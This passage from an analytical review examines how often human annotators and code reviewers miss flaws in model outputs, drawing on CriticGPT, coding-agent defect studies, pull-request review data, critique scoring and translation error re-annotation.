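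In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator rated answers that a first had called flawless, and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% and 6% figures have different denominators, so they don't show that people find four times as many serious flaws when they have a critique to read. The 24% covers only answers in which the model reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers that no model had filtered first. If the model had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, reviewers with critiques would have lowered the ratings of 6% of all the answers (0.25 × 0.24), the same share as without critiques. If it had reported problems in half, the share would have been 12%. The paper doesn't include the number of answers the model flagged, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

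The critiques may also have misled some reviewers, so some of the 24% could be mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary published alongside the paper, acknowledges that annotators sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's hallucinated problems. On the other hand, nobody in the audit reviewed the answers the model had passed, and some of those must have had flaws too.

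The 6% figure is useful on its own because it involves no model critiques. About one in seventeen "flawless" answers seems to have had a problem that another unaided person considered serious. The true share with serious flaws could be lower if some second annotators were wrong or just had different tastes, or higher because second annotators overlook flaws too. If they were always right when they objected but noticed only half of the seriously flawed answers, the true share would be 12%.

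The audit found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. The people who first rated the flawed answers had reported nothing wrong with them, like the annotators who gave perfect scores in the summary experiment.

### Weak points in the experiment

The same pool of annotators wrote the critiques and judged whether they were complete, so any bugs that the whole pool tends to miss make the human critiques look more complete than they are. Showing four critiques side by side reduces this problem, because a rater who reads about a bug in one critique can see that the others missed it. But it also means that if a model reports an obscure problem that doesn't exist, a rater who can't check it may mark the accurate critiques as incomplete.

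Besides disagreeing about completeness, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated answers without a reference bug. More experienced annotators checked a random sample of each rater's ratings (a median of 14%). Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, so the 62.8% win rate may understate the real difference in quality. But if raters disagreed because they couldn't verify the models' claims, the win rates could be too high or too low.

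The annotators were typical of the people OpenAI paid for this work, not the best reviewers available. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models they tested. The results therefore describe the critiques a language model developer actually gets, and don't show how well an expert could do.

A further experiment, on competition programming, limits the study's conclusions about assistance. Annotators saw two solutions to a difficult problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the model didn't significantly help them, and their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The researchers had drawn many samples from ChatGPT to find a correct solution to each problem, and they suspect that a single critique couldn't match that effort.

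On the hardest problems, neither the unaided annotators nor the critic could find the bug, so this negative result doesn't suggest that the annotators were thorough. It does mean that the models' advantage on the inserted bugs might not carry over to harder code. Choosing between two programs is also a different task from writing a critique.

The most important limitation for current use is that each answer was a single short program, with no other files to read. OpenAI notes that the work focused on errors a reviewer can point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. It also expects mistakes to become subtler as models improve. For both reasons, unaided reviewers would probably miss more in longer code.

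### What people miss when a coding agent does the work

Many programmers now use coding agents, which are models that plan a change, edit files and run tests with little supervision. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of what people miss in an agent's work, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with an agent that edited the code for them. In two of the tasks, the agent introduced a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the tests provided. They warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

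One task was to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The researchers recorded how far each attempt got:

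| Step reached | Attempts (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects in other ways. A critique only needs to mention a defect, so the most relevant number is how many defects people recognised. They recognised 30, or 32 if those two are included. At that rate of 45%, people would recognise all three defects in a program only about 9% of the time, assuming that recognising one defect doesn't affect the chance of recognising another.

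Most participants tried to check the code. The most common failure was making a check that wasn't relevant to the task. In 23 attempts, people did something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants rarely knew they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained (79%). A project that asks annotators how sure they are would therefore catch few of these omissions. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

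Programming skill made more difference than experience with coding agents, which had no measurable association with success. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed.

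Dissanayake and colleagues didn't ask participants for written critiques, and participants weren't strictly unaided, because they could question the agent. The success rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the refund task, so the 39% average would probably change a lot with different tasks. Still, each task involved only one function, so the amount of code doesn't explain the low rate.

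Security flaws can be even easier to overlook because a program that has them can still work perfectly for honest users. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a small sample of 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI-generated code. Only two developers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One did so without the AI's help, by noticing that the code took a user's identity from data the user could alter, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

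*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers take more care when they are told that a model wrote the code. It tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as model-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The researchers measured thoroughness by how small the steps were as reviewers scanned the code, and the steps were no smaller for labelled passages. The study didn't count the faults that reviewers found, so it can't show whether the extra time helped.

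### Bugs that get through review in real projects

Laboratory tasks are much smaller than the changes that agents make in real projects. Agents usually submit these changes as pull requests, which others can inspect before someone merges them into the main program. A bug that people discover only after a reviewed change is merged is a natural example of an omission.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses such bugs to test automated reviewers. It traces each bug to the pull request that introduced it. Within its top five comments, the best automated reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those they found afterwards.

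The 64.2% figure suggests that most of the bugs people found late were discoverable when the change was first proposed. An ordinary human reviewer might still have missed some of them, since the model may have knowledge the reviewer lacked. The difference between the two groups also fits the selection effect in the CriticGPT experiment, because the bugs people catch first are easier for models too. The automated reviewers had more trouble with large pull requests that mixed different kinds of changes, and with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. These figures don't separate model-written code from human-written code, so they are evidence about code review in general.

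In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied code written by agents. They followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects and searched for later ones that fixed them. Within 30 days, 4.5% of 4,505 agent pull requests received a fix that the researchers could verify, mostly with the help of a model. Over a shared period, the rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

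The 4.5% doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers miss, because the denominator includes pull requests that had no bugs and the numerator leaves out bugs that nobody noticed or fixed within a month. The data end in July 2025, so they cover much older agents than those now in use.

Bug rates may also change over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and compares agents' pull requests with people's in each quarter. It suggests that a decline in the results may be due to reviewers getting better at judging AI contributions or to the agents improving. Only the first explanation would mean that reviewers now overlook less.

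A more basic problem with these records is that perhaps nobody reviewed the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. Agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People left a recorded review on about 16% of the pull requests, and about 61% had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but a bug in an unreviewed change is not evidence of how well people review.

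When people do review agents' code, they don't seem to give it less attention than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more thorough, or the code may have had more problems to discuss.

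Reviewers at work also have less time per change than the annotators, who spent fifty minutes on a few dozen lines. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden on reviewers. Developers blamed more and larger pull requests, quality problems, pressure to be productive, and authors who didn't take enough responsibility for their code. Those who used AI to help with reviews didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

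Companies that sell coding agents describe the same problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per Anthropic engineer grew by 200% in a year, and that customers say reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its automated reviewer. If the pull requests were comparable and the new comments were valid, human reviewers had previously left at least 38% of pull requests without a substantive comment they deserved. But Anthropic was promoting the product, and a substantive comment isn't necessarily about a severe flaw.

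Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that autonomous systems quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported that a model reviews every internal pull request at the company. This makes it harder to repeat the 2024 comparison in everyday work, because fewer programmers there now review code without a model's comments available.

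## What human-written critiques contain when they are scored point by point

The raters in the CriticGPT experiment gave each critique a single score for completeness, which doesn't show how much of the possible criticism it contained. Sun and colleagues tried to measure this by splitting critiques into separate statements and counting them. They found that 100 human-written critiques were mostly accurate but covered only about half of the points in the reference critiques. Whether the annotators are to blame for the missing half depends on who wrote the references and what the annotators were asked to write.

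### How the scoring works

GPT-4 writes the reference critique and a correct answer to check statements against. It also splits the reference critique and the critique being scored into statements. A judge, either a person or GPT-4, then marks which statements in the scored critique are true and which reference statements it states or logically implies.

In the paper's worked example, Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the question is which one. The model picks Kevin, although its own explanation says that Nick is injured. A critique written by Vicuna-33B, an open model, calls this answer correct and complains only that the explanation is unclear. Five of its seven statements are true, so its precision is 5/7, or 0.71. It covers two of the five reference points, so its recall is 2/5, or 0.40. The F1 score is 2 × 5/7 × 2/5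 divided by 5/7 + 2/5, which is 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper prints 10/39, but its own formula gives 20/39.)

This score is generous for a critique that missed the fatal flaw, which is that the answer is wrong. One of the critique's true statements is that Nick is injured, which isn't a criticism. The two reference points it covers are that the injured person is less versatile and that the model should interpret the question correctly. Because every statement has the same weight, missing a severe flaw lowers the score no more than missing a piece of general advice.

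Scoring point by point is still more informative than checking whether a critique reaches the right verdict. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people reviewed model critiques and found that 26.0% had the right verdict but were of low quality. The scores also have some practical value, since the higher-scoring of two critiques usually led to a better revision.

### What the scores show

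The human critiques came from a dataset that Meta built to train a critique model, described in *Shepherd* (2023) by Wang, Yu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues took 100 flawed answers from the dataset, each with one human critique, and added two critiques per answer from randomly chosen models, including GPT-3.5 and several open models. Two postgraduate students marked the statements, and a third reviewed their work and settled disagreements.

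| Measure | Human critiques (100) | Model critiques (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per critique | 3.31 | 8.10 |
| Precision, all statements pooled | 87.6% | 71.9% |
| Recall, all statements pooled | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| F1, all statements pooled | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| Precision, averaged over critiques | 85.4% | 71.1% |
| Recall, averaged over critiques | 51.0% | 54.4% |
| F1, averaged over critiques | 58.2% | 58.2% |

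The human critiques were much more precise than the model critiques and slightly less complete. On average, a human critique contained 0.4 false statements and a model critique 2.3. The references averaged 7.02 statements, of which the human critiques covered 3.4 and the model critiques 3.7. The model critiques contained more than twice as many statements as the human critiques and covered 9% more of the reference points.

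The 3.4-point difference in average recall could be due to chance. The paper doesn't give a margin of error, but if the standard deviation of recall across critiques were 30 points, the average for 100 human critiques would have a standard error of 3 points. The data are therefore weak evidence that people leave out more than the models did, and the more striking result is that both left out about half.

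Human critiques differed from each other mainly in how much they covered. When GPT-4 marked the human critiques, its recall scores correlated at 0.84 with the F1 scores based on the students' marks, as strongly as its own F1 scores did. Its precision scores correlated at only 0.36, probably because most of the critiques were accurate.

Measured recall also depends on who marks the critiques. In a separate ranking, GPT-4 scored the recall of human critiques from the same dataset at 60.7%, about ten points higher than the students did. Human critiques ranked above those of one model (51.1%) and below those of three others (64.3% to 70.7%).

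### Why a good critique can have low recall

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write reference critiques containing "critical comments and helpful suggestions". They gave the competing models essentially the same instructions, but the human annotators had worked from different ones. A model could therefore gain recall by making the kinds of suggestions GPT-4 tends to make, while a person who reported only errors would lose recall for omitting them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with creative tasks, where useful suggestions vary too much for anyone to collect them all. This also applies to some extent to suggestions for improving any answer.

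The Kevin and Nick example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a critique says that the answer is wrong, that Nick is correct, and that the injured person must be the less versatile one. This fully explains the severe flaw, but the reference contains two more points, that the model seems to have misunderstood the context and that it should interpret the question correctly. If a strict judge didn't count these as implied, the critique's recall would be 3/5, or 0.6, which isn't far above the human average.

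Counting statements is also a poor way to count flaws. One example that Sun and colleagues used to teach GPT-4 how to split critiques is a critique of an answer that wrongly rejected sunlight as the oldest source of heat on Earth. It is split into six statements, four of which are about where sunlight comes from and where it goes. Another example says only that a summary left out a boxer's victory in a rematch, and it remains one statement. Each critique describes one flaw, but if both were used as references, a critique that missed the first flaw would lose up to six points, and one that missed the second would lose one.

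The small number of statements in the human critiques almost fully explains their recall. If each statement could cover only one reference point, 3.31 statements could cover at most 47% of 7.02 points. Actual recall was slightly higher because one statement can imply several points. To reach much higher recall, annotators would have had to write much more, so it matters whether they were asked to.

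### What the Shepherd annotators were asked to write

Wang and colleagues told annotators to identify all the errors they could. Annotators could skip minor issues but not critical errors, which were defined as those whose correction would make the answer mostly right. This is close to the standard for a comprehensive critique, and the guidelines set no length limit.

The annotators also had an unusual advantage because they could see the correct answer next to the model's answer. They would almost certainly notice that the model had picked the wrong option, although they might still miss a faulty step in its reasoning. The models that Sun and colleagues tested saw only the question and the flawed answer. This difference probably explains part of the human lead in precision. The comparison also favored the models in one way, because the references helped them with recall.

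Annotators were supposed to say where each error was, why it was wrong and how to correct it, which takes about three statements per flaw. In the guidelines' arithmetic example, a good critique says that the first calculation is wrong, that 48/2 is 24, and that the total should therefore be 72. The average human critique had 3.31 statements, enough to describe roughly one flaw. Many of the answers were choices between a few options or short judgements about whether one sentence implied another, and some of these probably had only one severe flaw. Many of the critiques may therefore have been comprehensive despite their low recall.

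Some of the apparent omissions may also have arisen after the annotators finished. Wang and colleagues sorted errors into six types and later deleted all feedback on two of them, redundancy and inconsistency with the context, because they found it unhelpful. Redundancy is usually a minor flaw, but inconsistency can be severe. In the guidelines' example, someone catches 10 fish in the context but 5 in the answer. If an annotator reported an error like this along with one of the four remaining types, the published critique contains only the other error. Anyone who compares that critique with a reference will count the deleted error as one the annotator missed. The paper doesn't report how many points they deleted.

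Wang and colleagues don't describe any check for missed errors. They assessed quality in some way, but only one annotator reviewed each answer, so there was no second list of errors to compare with the first. Their examples of bad critiques are vague, lack a justification, copy the correct answer or are empty, and none is included because it missed an error. An annotator who studied these examples would learn how to explain an error properly, but not that a critique fails if it finds only one of two errors.

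### What people wrote under other instructions

Two other collections show how critiques vary with the task and the rules for which ones are kept. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) asked people to explain what was wrong with short Python programs that had failed their tests. *HelpSteer3*, from NVIDIA, asked for feedback on answers to a wide range of user requests.

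| | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *HelpSteer3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators had to write | All critical errors, with reasons and corrections | What is wrong with the program and how to fix it | A verdict on helpfulness, then an explanation |
| Requested length | No stated limit | About 1–4 sentences | 2–10 sentences (50–250 words) |
| Average length | Not reported | 69 words | 438 characters, or roughly 75 words |
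| Help available | The correct answer | Unit tests | Internet sources, but no language models |
| Annotators per answer | One | One | Three to five |
| Main filter | Two error types deleted | Annotator's own repair passes all tests | Three critiques with the closest verdicts kept |

### Feedback on programs that failed their tests

Annotators working for Chen and colleagues saw up to ten failed programs for each task and picked one that looked easy to fix. They wrote feedback on it, then repaired it with as few changes as possible. The researchers kept the feedback only if they judged it correct, the changes were small and the repaired program passed all the tests. An annotator spent an average of 27 minutes on each program and received $23 for it.

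This is the closest any of the three collections comes to checking for omissions. If a repaired program passes every test, the annotator has fixed every bug that the tests reveal. But each task had only three tests, so some bugs could survive. The researchers also checked whether the feedback was correct, not whether it mentioned every repair, so an annotator could fix two bugs and describe only one.

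Chen and colleagues inspected 50 pieces of feedback written by people and 50 by InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. The human feedback addressed an average of 1.8 bugs, and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Across the full dataset, InstructGPT wrote an average of 24 words, about a third as many as the annotators. In 14% of the inspected cases, it wrongly suggested that no feedback was needed, and in another 8% it gave unrelated feedback. In one task, a program should have counted the letters whose position in a string matched their position in the alphabet, but it counted capital letters instead. InstructGPT wrote only "Great job!", while the annotator explained the error and suggested two ways to fix it.

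This is the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found. InstructGPT is an old model, and current ones should do better. But the contrast shows that people don't always write less than models. The result depends on which model they are compared with and what task each was given.

The 1.8 figure can't be turned into a recall score because the researchers counted the bugs that the feedback addressed, not all the bugs in the programs. The programs were also easier than average. CodeGen wrote them and had failed about 321 tasks, but the final dataset contains 195 programs. It leaves out programs that people found too hard to repair, where an annotator would be most likely to overlook something.

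### Feedback filtered by agreement

The HelpSteer3 annotators had to begin their feedback by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. They then had to explain the rating, which doesn't require listing every flaw. For example, an annotator can justify "mostly helpful" with two compliments and one complaint. Each annotator reviewed two answers to the same request and could look at both before finalising their feedback, partly to prevent overly harsh comments about minor issues.

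In one published example, three annotators critiqued an answer about "tourism marriage", which the model took to mean a destination wedding. The first rated the answer mostly helpful but described only what it did well, without explaining why it wasn't perfectly helpful. The second gave the same rating and complained that some points were too generic to include. The third rated it perfectly helpful. Only the second critique mentioned a flaw, and it was a minor one.

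The team collected several critiques per answer because different people notice different problems. But it kept only the three whose verdicts on helpfulness were closest, since people with unusual verdicts tended to be mistaken. If four people call an answer perfectly helpful and a fifth calls it slightly helpful, the fifth may have misunderstood it, or may be the only one to have noticed a severe flaw. Either way, the filter removes the fifth critique. When even the three closest verdicts were too far apart, the team dropped the answer from the training data for its feedback model, reasoning that such disagreement usually means someone overlooked or misunderstood something important. This rule keeps confused critiques out of the data, but it also removes many of the cases in which an omission would be easiest to see.

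The people who edited the answers read each one along with its critiques, so they could have served as another check, but they had to make only the changes the critiques called for. In the wedding example, one editor added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad, and the team classed this as part of a bad edit because nobody had asked for it. The rule made sense because the team was training a model to follow feedback, and its researchers found that the annotators who wrote the feedback were right much more often than the editors who disagreed with them. However, it also meant that an editor who noticed a severe flaw that the critiques had missed wasn't supposed to fix it.

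The team suspects that editors were reluctant to identify problems because every major problem meant more work. The feedback writers didn't have this incentive because they never had to make the changes. A project that asks the same person to criticise and repair an answer, as Chen and colleagues did, may therefore get shorter lists of flaws unless something like a test forces the person to address them all.

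### Did people overlook flaws or choose not to mention them?

Many people seem to stop writing a critique once they have made their main points, even when the length limit leaves room for more. The HelpSteer3 annotators could write up to 250 words but used less than a third of that on average. They wrote only slightly more than the annotators in the programming study, who had been asked for one to four sentences, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Critiques of code were longer than the HelpSteer3 average, at 519 characters, and critiques of answers in languages other than English were shorter, at 339. The HelpSteer3 team attributes this variation to how much there was to check and report.

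In the data from Sun and colleagues, most of the missing half probably arose because the annotators were allowed to skip minor issues, while GPT-4's references included general suggestions. The annotators also had the correct answers, so they are unlikely to have overlooked half of the severe flaws. But the guidelines required them to report every critical error, so any severe flaw they left out was a real failure.

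We can't tell from the published scores how often this happened, because they don't separate severe flaws from minor flaws, explanations and advice. To find out, someone could mark which of the roughly 700 reference statements describe severe flaws and calculate recall for those alone. A second reader would also have to look for severe flaws that GPT-4 had missed.

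## What a second annotator finds that the first one missed

The published Shepherd data lack evidence of real flaws that the first annotator left out, and a second annotator can supply it. Researchers have used second annotators most on translations and other generated text, where people usually mark and label errors instead of writing free-form critiques. Marks contain less information than critiques but are easier to compare because each one covers particular words.

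A second annotator can find naturally occurring errors that the first one missed, but not those that both overlook. The second annotator can either start from scratch or review the first one's marks. Starting from scratch keeps the two lists of errors independent, which capture-recapture requires to estimate the total number of errors. But when only one annotator marks something, either the other missed an error or the mark is a false alarm. A reviewer judges every existing mark and can then look for more errors, but may trust the existing marks too much.

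### Professional translators who reviewed finished work

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators at Google to review error marks on news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators mark the words affected by each error, choose its type and rate it major or minor.

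Three translators first marked each document separately. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks from automatic systems based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now old models. The researchers didn't tell reviewers where the marks came from. The ranges in the table cover the two language pairs.

| For every 100 existing marks | Reviewing their own | Reviewing a colleague's | Reviewing an automatic system's |
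|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10–11 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Changed | 6–8 | 12–13 | 23–28 |
| Kept | 81–83 | 62–67 | 48 |
| Added | 30–41 | 55–59 | 174–202 |

If the colleague was always right, the first translator found about 56% of the errors in the Chinese–English data and 59% in the English–German data. In the Chinese–English data, a colleague deleted about 25 of every 100 marks the first translator had made and added 59, which gives 134 errors, of which the first translator had found 75. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are averages over reviewers.

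On a second reading, translators also added many errors to their own lists. They had the same knowledge both times, so a lack of expertise can't explain all of these misses. If a translator has the same independent chance of noticing any error on each reading, the additions imply a chance of 66% for Chinese–English and 54% for English–German. At those rates, one reading of a text with three errors would catch all three only 29% or 16% of the time, respectively. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out errors that the translator would never notice.

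Reviewers added far more errors to the automatic systems' lists than to other translators' lists, mainly because the automatic lists were short. Translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems. After review, the automatic lists were roughly as long as a translator's first list, while translators' lists reviewed by a colleague were about a third longer than that. The automatic marks saved 2–12% of the time and improved agreement with the reviewed human lists. But with these systems, one translator and an automatic list found fewer errors than two translators.

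### How many of the missed errors were major?

Riley and colleagues don't report how many of the added errors were major. Most could be minor, and the usual MQM scoring formula gives a minor error a fifth of the weight of a major one.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared translators' independent annotations from the same 2023 translation competition. They counted two marks as matching if they overlapped by at least one character, whatever type or severity the translators chose. The F1 score was 0.51, which means that if two annotators make the same number of marks, each matches about half of the other's.

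Translators agreed more about major errors (a score of 0.45) than minor ones (0.33), but more than half of the major errors one translator marked had no match among the other's. In some of these cases, the other translator didn't miss the error, but marked the same words and called it minor.

Translators agreed even less about which passages had no errors, with an F1 score of only 0.10. When one translator found a passage flawless, another usually marked something in it. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the low score to the length of the passages and to disagreement about minor errors. The translators disagreed much more often than the 6% in OpenAI's second look at "flawless" answers, but OpenAI counted only problems serious enough for a poor rating.

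### Errors people miss but accept when they see them

The two translation studies together give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement comes from omissions. A translator working alone matches about 51% of a colleague's marks, while one reviewing the colleague's list keeps or changes about 77%. The 26-percentage-point difference represents marks that the reviewer probably wouldn't have made alone but accepts as errors. The reviewer rejects the remaining 23%, which are either false alarms or differences of opinion. The comparison is imprecise because Riley and colleagues used only news.

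Some of those 26 points may come from reviewers trusting the existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding artificial marks to one document in each language pair. For each mark, they picked one or two random words from text where none of the three translators had marked anything, and labelled them as a major error. Reviewers deleted 82% of these marks in the Chinese–English document and 71% in the English–German one, though one reviewer kept 79%.

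If reviewers were as uncritical of a colleague's marks as they were of random ones, misplaced trust would explain a little under half of the 26 points. The true share could be higher, because a colleague's mistaken marks are probably more convincing than random ones.

Riley and colleagues also checked whether the revised lists were better or just longer. They measured agreement between lists from people who hadn't seen each other's marks, before and after review. The F1 score for marked characters rose from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37 in the Chinese–English data and from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 in the English–German data. Additions that reflected only personal taste probably wouldn't have caused this increase. But agreement was still low, so even the reviewed lists must have differed in many of the errors they included.

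### Ten people reading the same paragraph

An older experiment used many more annotators. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had ten crowd workers mark each of about 1,300 short news paragraphs, using a new method called Scarecrow. Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had written most of the paragraphs. These models made blunders that are now rare, such as suggesting that readers have a dress stitched at a spa, so as a measure of text quality the results are mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for studying how differently people read the same text.

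The workers were better prepared than most. Dou and colleagues paid each of them $40 to complete a training course with a test, and accepted only those who scored at least 90 out of 100. Workers spent a median of three and a half minutes on a paragraph. The researchers used ten people per paragraph because pilot studies had shown that each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing a given error, although most of the errors they reported were real.

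They then compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. Recall is the share of words marked by any of the other nine that the worker also marked, and precision is the share of words the worker marked that at least one of the other nine also marked. The last two columns estimate how many errors of each type three or ten people would catch, assuming each person's chance of noticing any given error is independent and equal to the recall for that type.

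| Error type | Recall of one worker | Precision of one worker | Estimated coverage, three workers | Estimated coverage, ten workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 35% | 88% | 73% | 99% |
| Straying from or contradicting the opening sentence | 31% | 88% | 67% | 98% |
| Incoherence | 15% | 69% | 39% | 80% |
| Bad arithmetic | 14% | 72% | 36% | 78% |
| Self-contradiction | 9% | 51% | 25% | 61% |
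| Grammar and usage | 4% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| Factual error | 3% | 22% | 9% | 26% |
| Violation of common sense | 2% | 17% | 6% | 18% |

By these estimates, ten people would find almost all the repetition but miss most of the factual errors. A single coverage figure for a team of annotators can therefore be misleading. A project could add annotators until they found nothing new in the easy categories and still have an incomplete list of factual errors.

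The true detection rates for the less visible types were probably higher than the table suggests. The comparison counted a match only if people marked the same words and chose the same error type. A worker who called a sentence incoherent didn't match one who called it a violation of common sense, though both had noticed a problem. Workers also weren't supposed to look up facts, so they marked a factual error only if they already knew the statement was wrong, and used a separate label for claims that needed checking online. For other types, the estimates for ten people are probably too high, because some errors are much harder to see than others of the same type.

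### One mark out of ten

If one worker marks an error and nine don't, either nine people missed it or one person was wrong, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Suppose every violation of common sense that workers marked was real, and each worker had a 2% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of nine others would also mark it is 1 − 0.98^9, or 17%, which matches the precision in the table. We would therefore expect the same low precision from competent people looking for errors that are very hard to see as from people who each made different false complaints.

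For factual errors, the same formula predicts a precision of 24%, and the measured figure was 22%. Of the words that anyone marked as a factual error, only 12% were given the same label by a second worker, compared with 61% for text that strayed from the opening sentence. Dou and colleagues assume that each worker has high precision and low recall, but for the rare error types they base this on what they saw in their pilots.

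Agreement doesn't prove that an error is real either. Straying from the opening sentence was one of the error types workers agreed on most, but it was also the one they marked most often in paragraphs written by people. Dou and colleagues suspect that it had more false alarms than other types. The expert check in *Real-World Summarization* showed that false alarms can also be common when annotators are less well prepared.

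A more direct test is to show people each other's marks and ask whether the marks are right. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. They then judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. They didn't have to reach a consensus, so an item could keep several labels if each had a reasonable explanation.

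The annotators also judged their own explanations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these judgements to define error more strictly, counting a label as a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects their own explanation. This separates slips from differences of opinion.

The same approach would work for critiques. If other annotators accept a complaint after reading it, their own critiques probably omitted a real flaw. If they reject it and the person who wrote it does too, it was probably a false alarm. If the writer still defends it, the annotators disagree, and counting the complaint as an omission would make the others' recall look too low.

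### Errors that both annotators overlooked

*JuICE* (2026) used this kind of validation on recent model answers, and its results also show how much two people can both miss. The project recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh to mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers. In one example, a story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

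Two people and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked each answer separately. Each person then judged the other's marks, and both judged the models' marks. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who judged it agreed.

The final dataset has 7,470 errors, or 7.1 per answer. People marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer. Even if that average is per person and the two annotators never marked the same error, together they found only about 4.5 of the 7.1. More than a third of the errors were therefore ones that both annotators missed but accepted when a model pointed them out.

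Comparing only the two human lists would not have revealed any of these. Not all were severe, and people may have accepted some weak suggestions from the models. The models don't provide a complete list either. When the researchers later tested ten models on the errors that people found, the best one caught 48%.

Requiring annotators to agree removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real errors that only one of them knows enough to recognise. *JuICE* describes its dataset as conservative and not meant to include every error.

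### Critiques of critiques

A reviewer can also read someone else's critique and write a critique of it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is easier than criticising the original answer. They recruited 32 graduates, most with full-time annotation experience, and gave them exam questions in reading, mathematics and reasoning.

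At the first level, a participant answered a multiple-choice question and explained the answer. At the second, another participant read two such answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the third, someone read two critiques along with the original answers, criticised the critiques and also answered the question. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question and couldn't use outside sources.

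| Task | Accuracy: answer, critique, critique of critiques | Average minutes | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49%, 58%, 61% | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 | 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 66%, 83%, 91% | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 | 3.2, 3.9, 4.0 |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 79%, 84% | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 |
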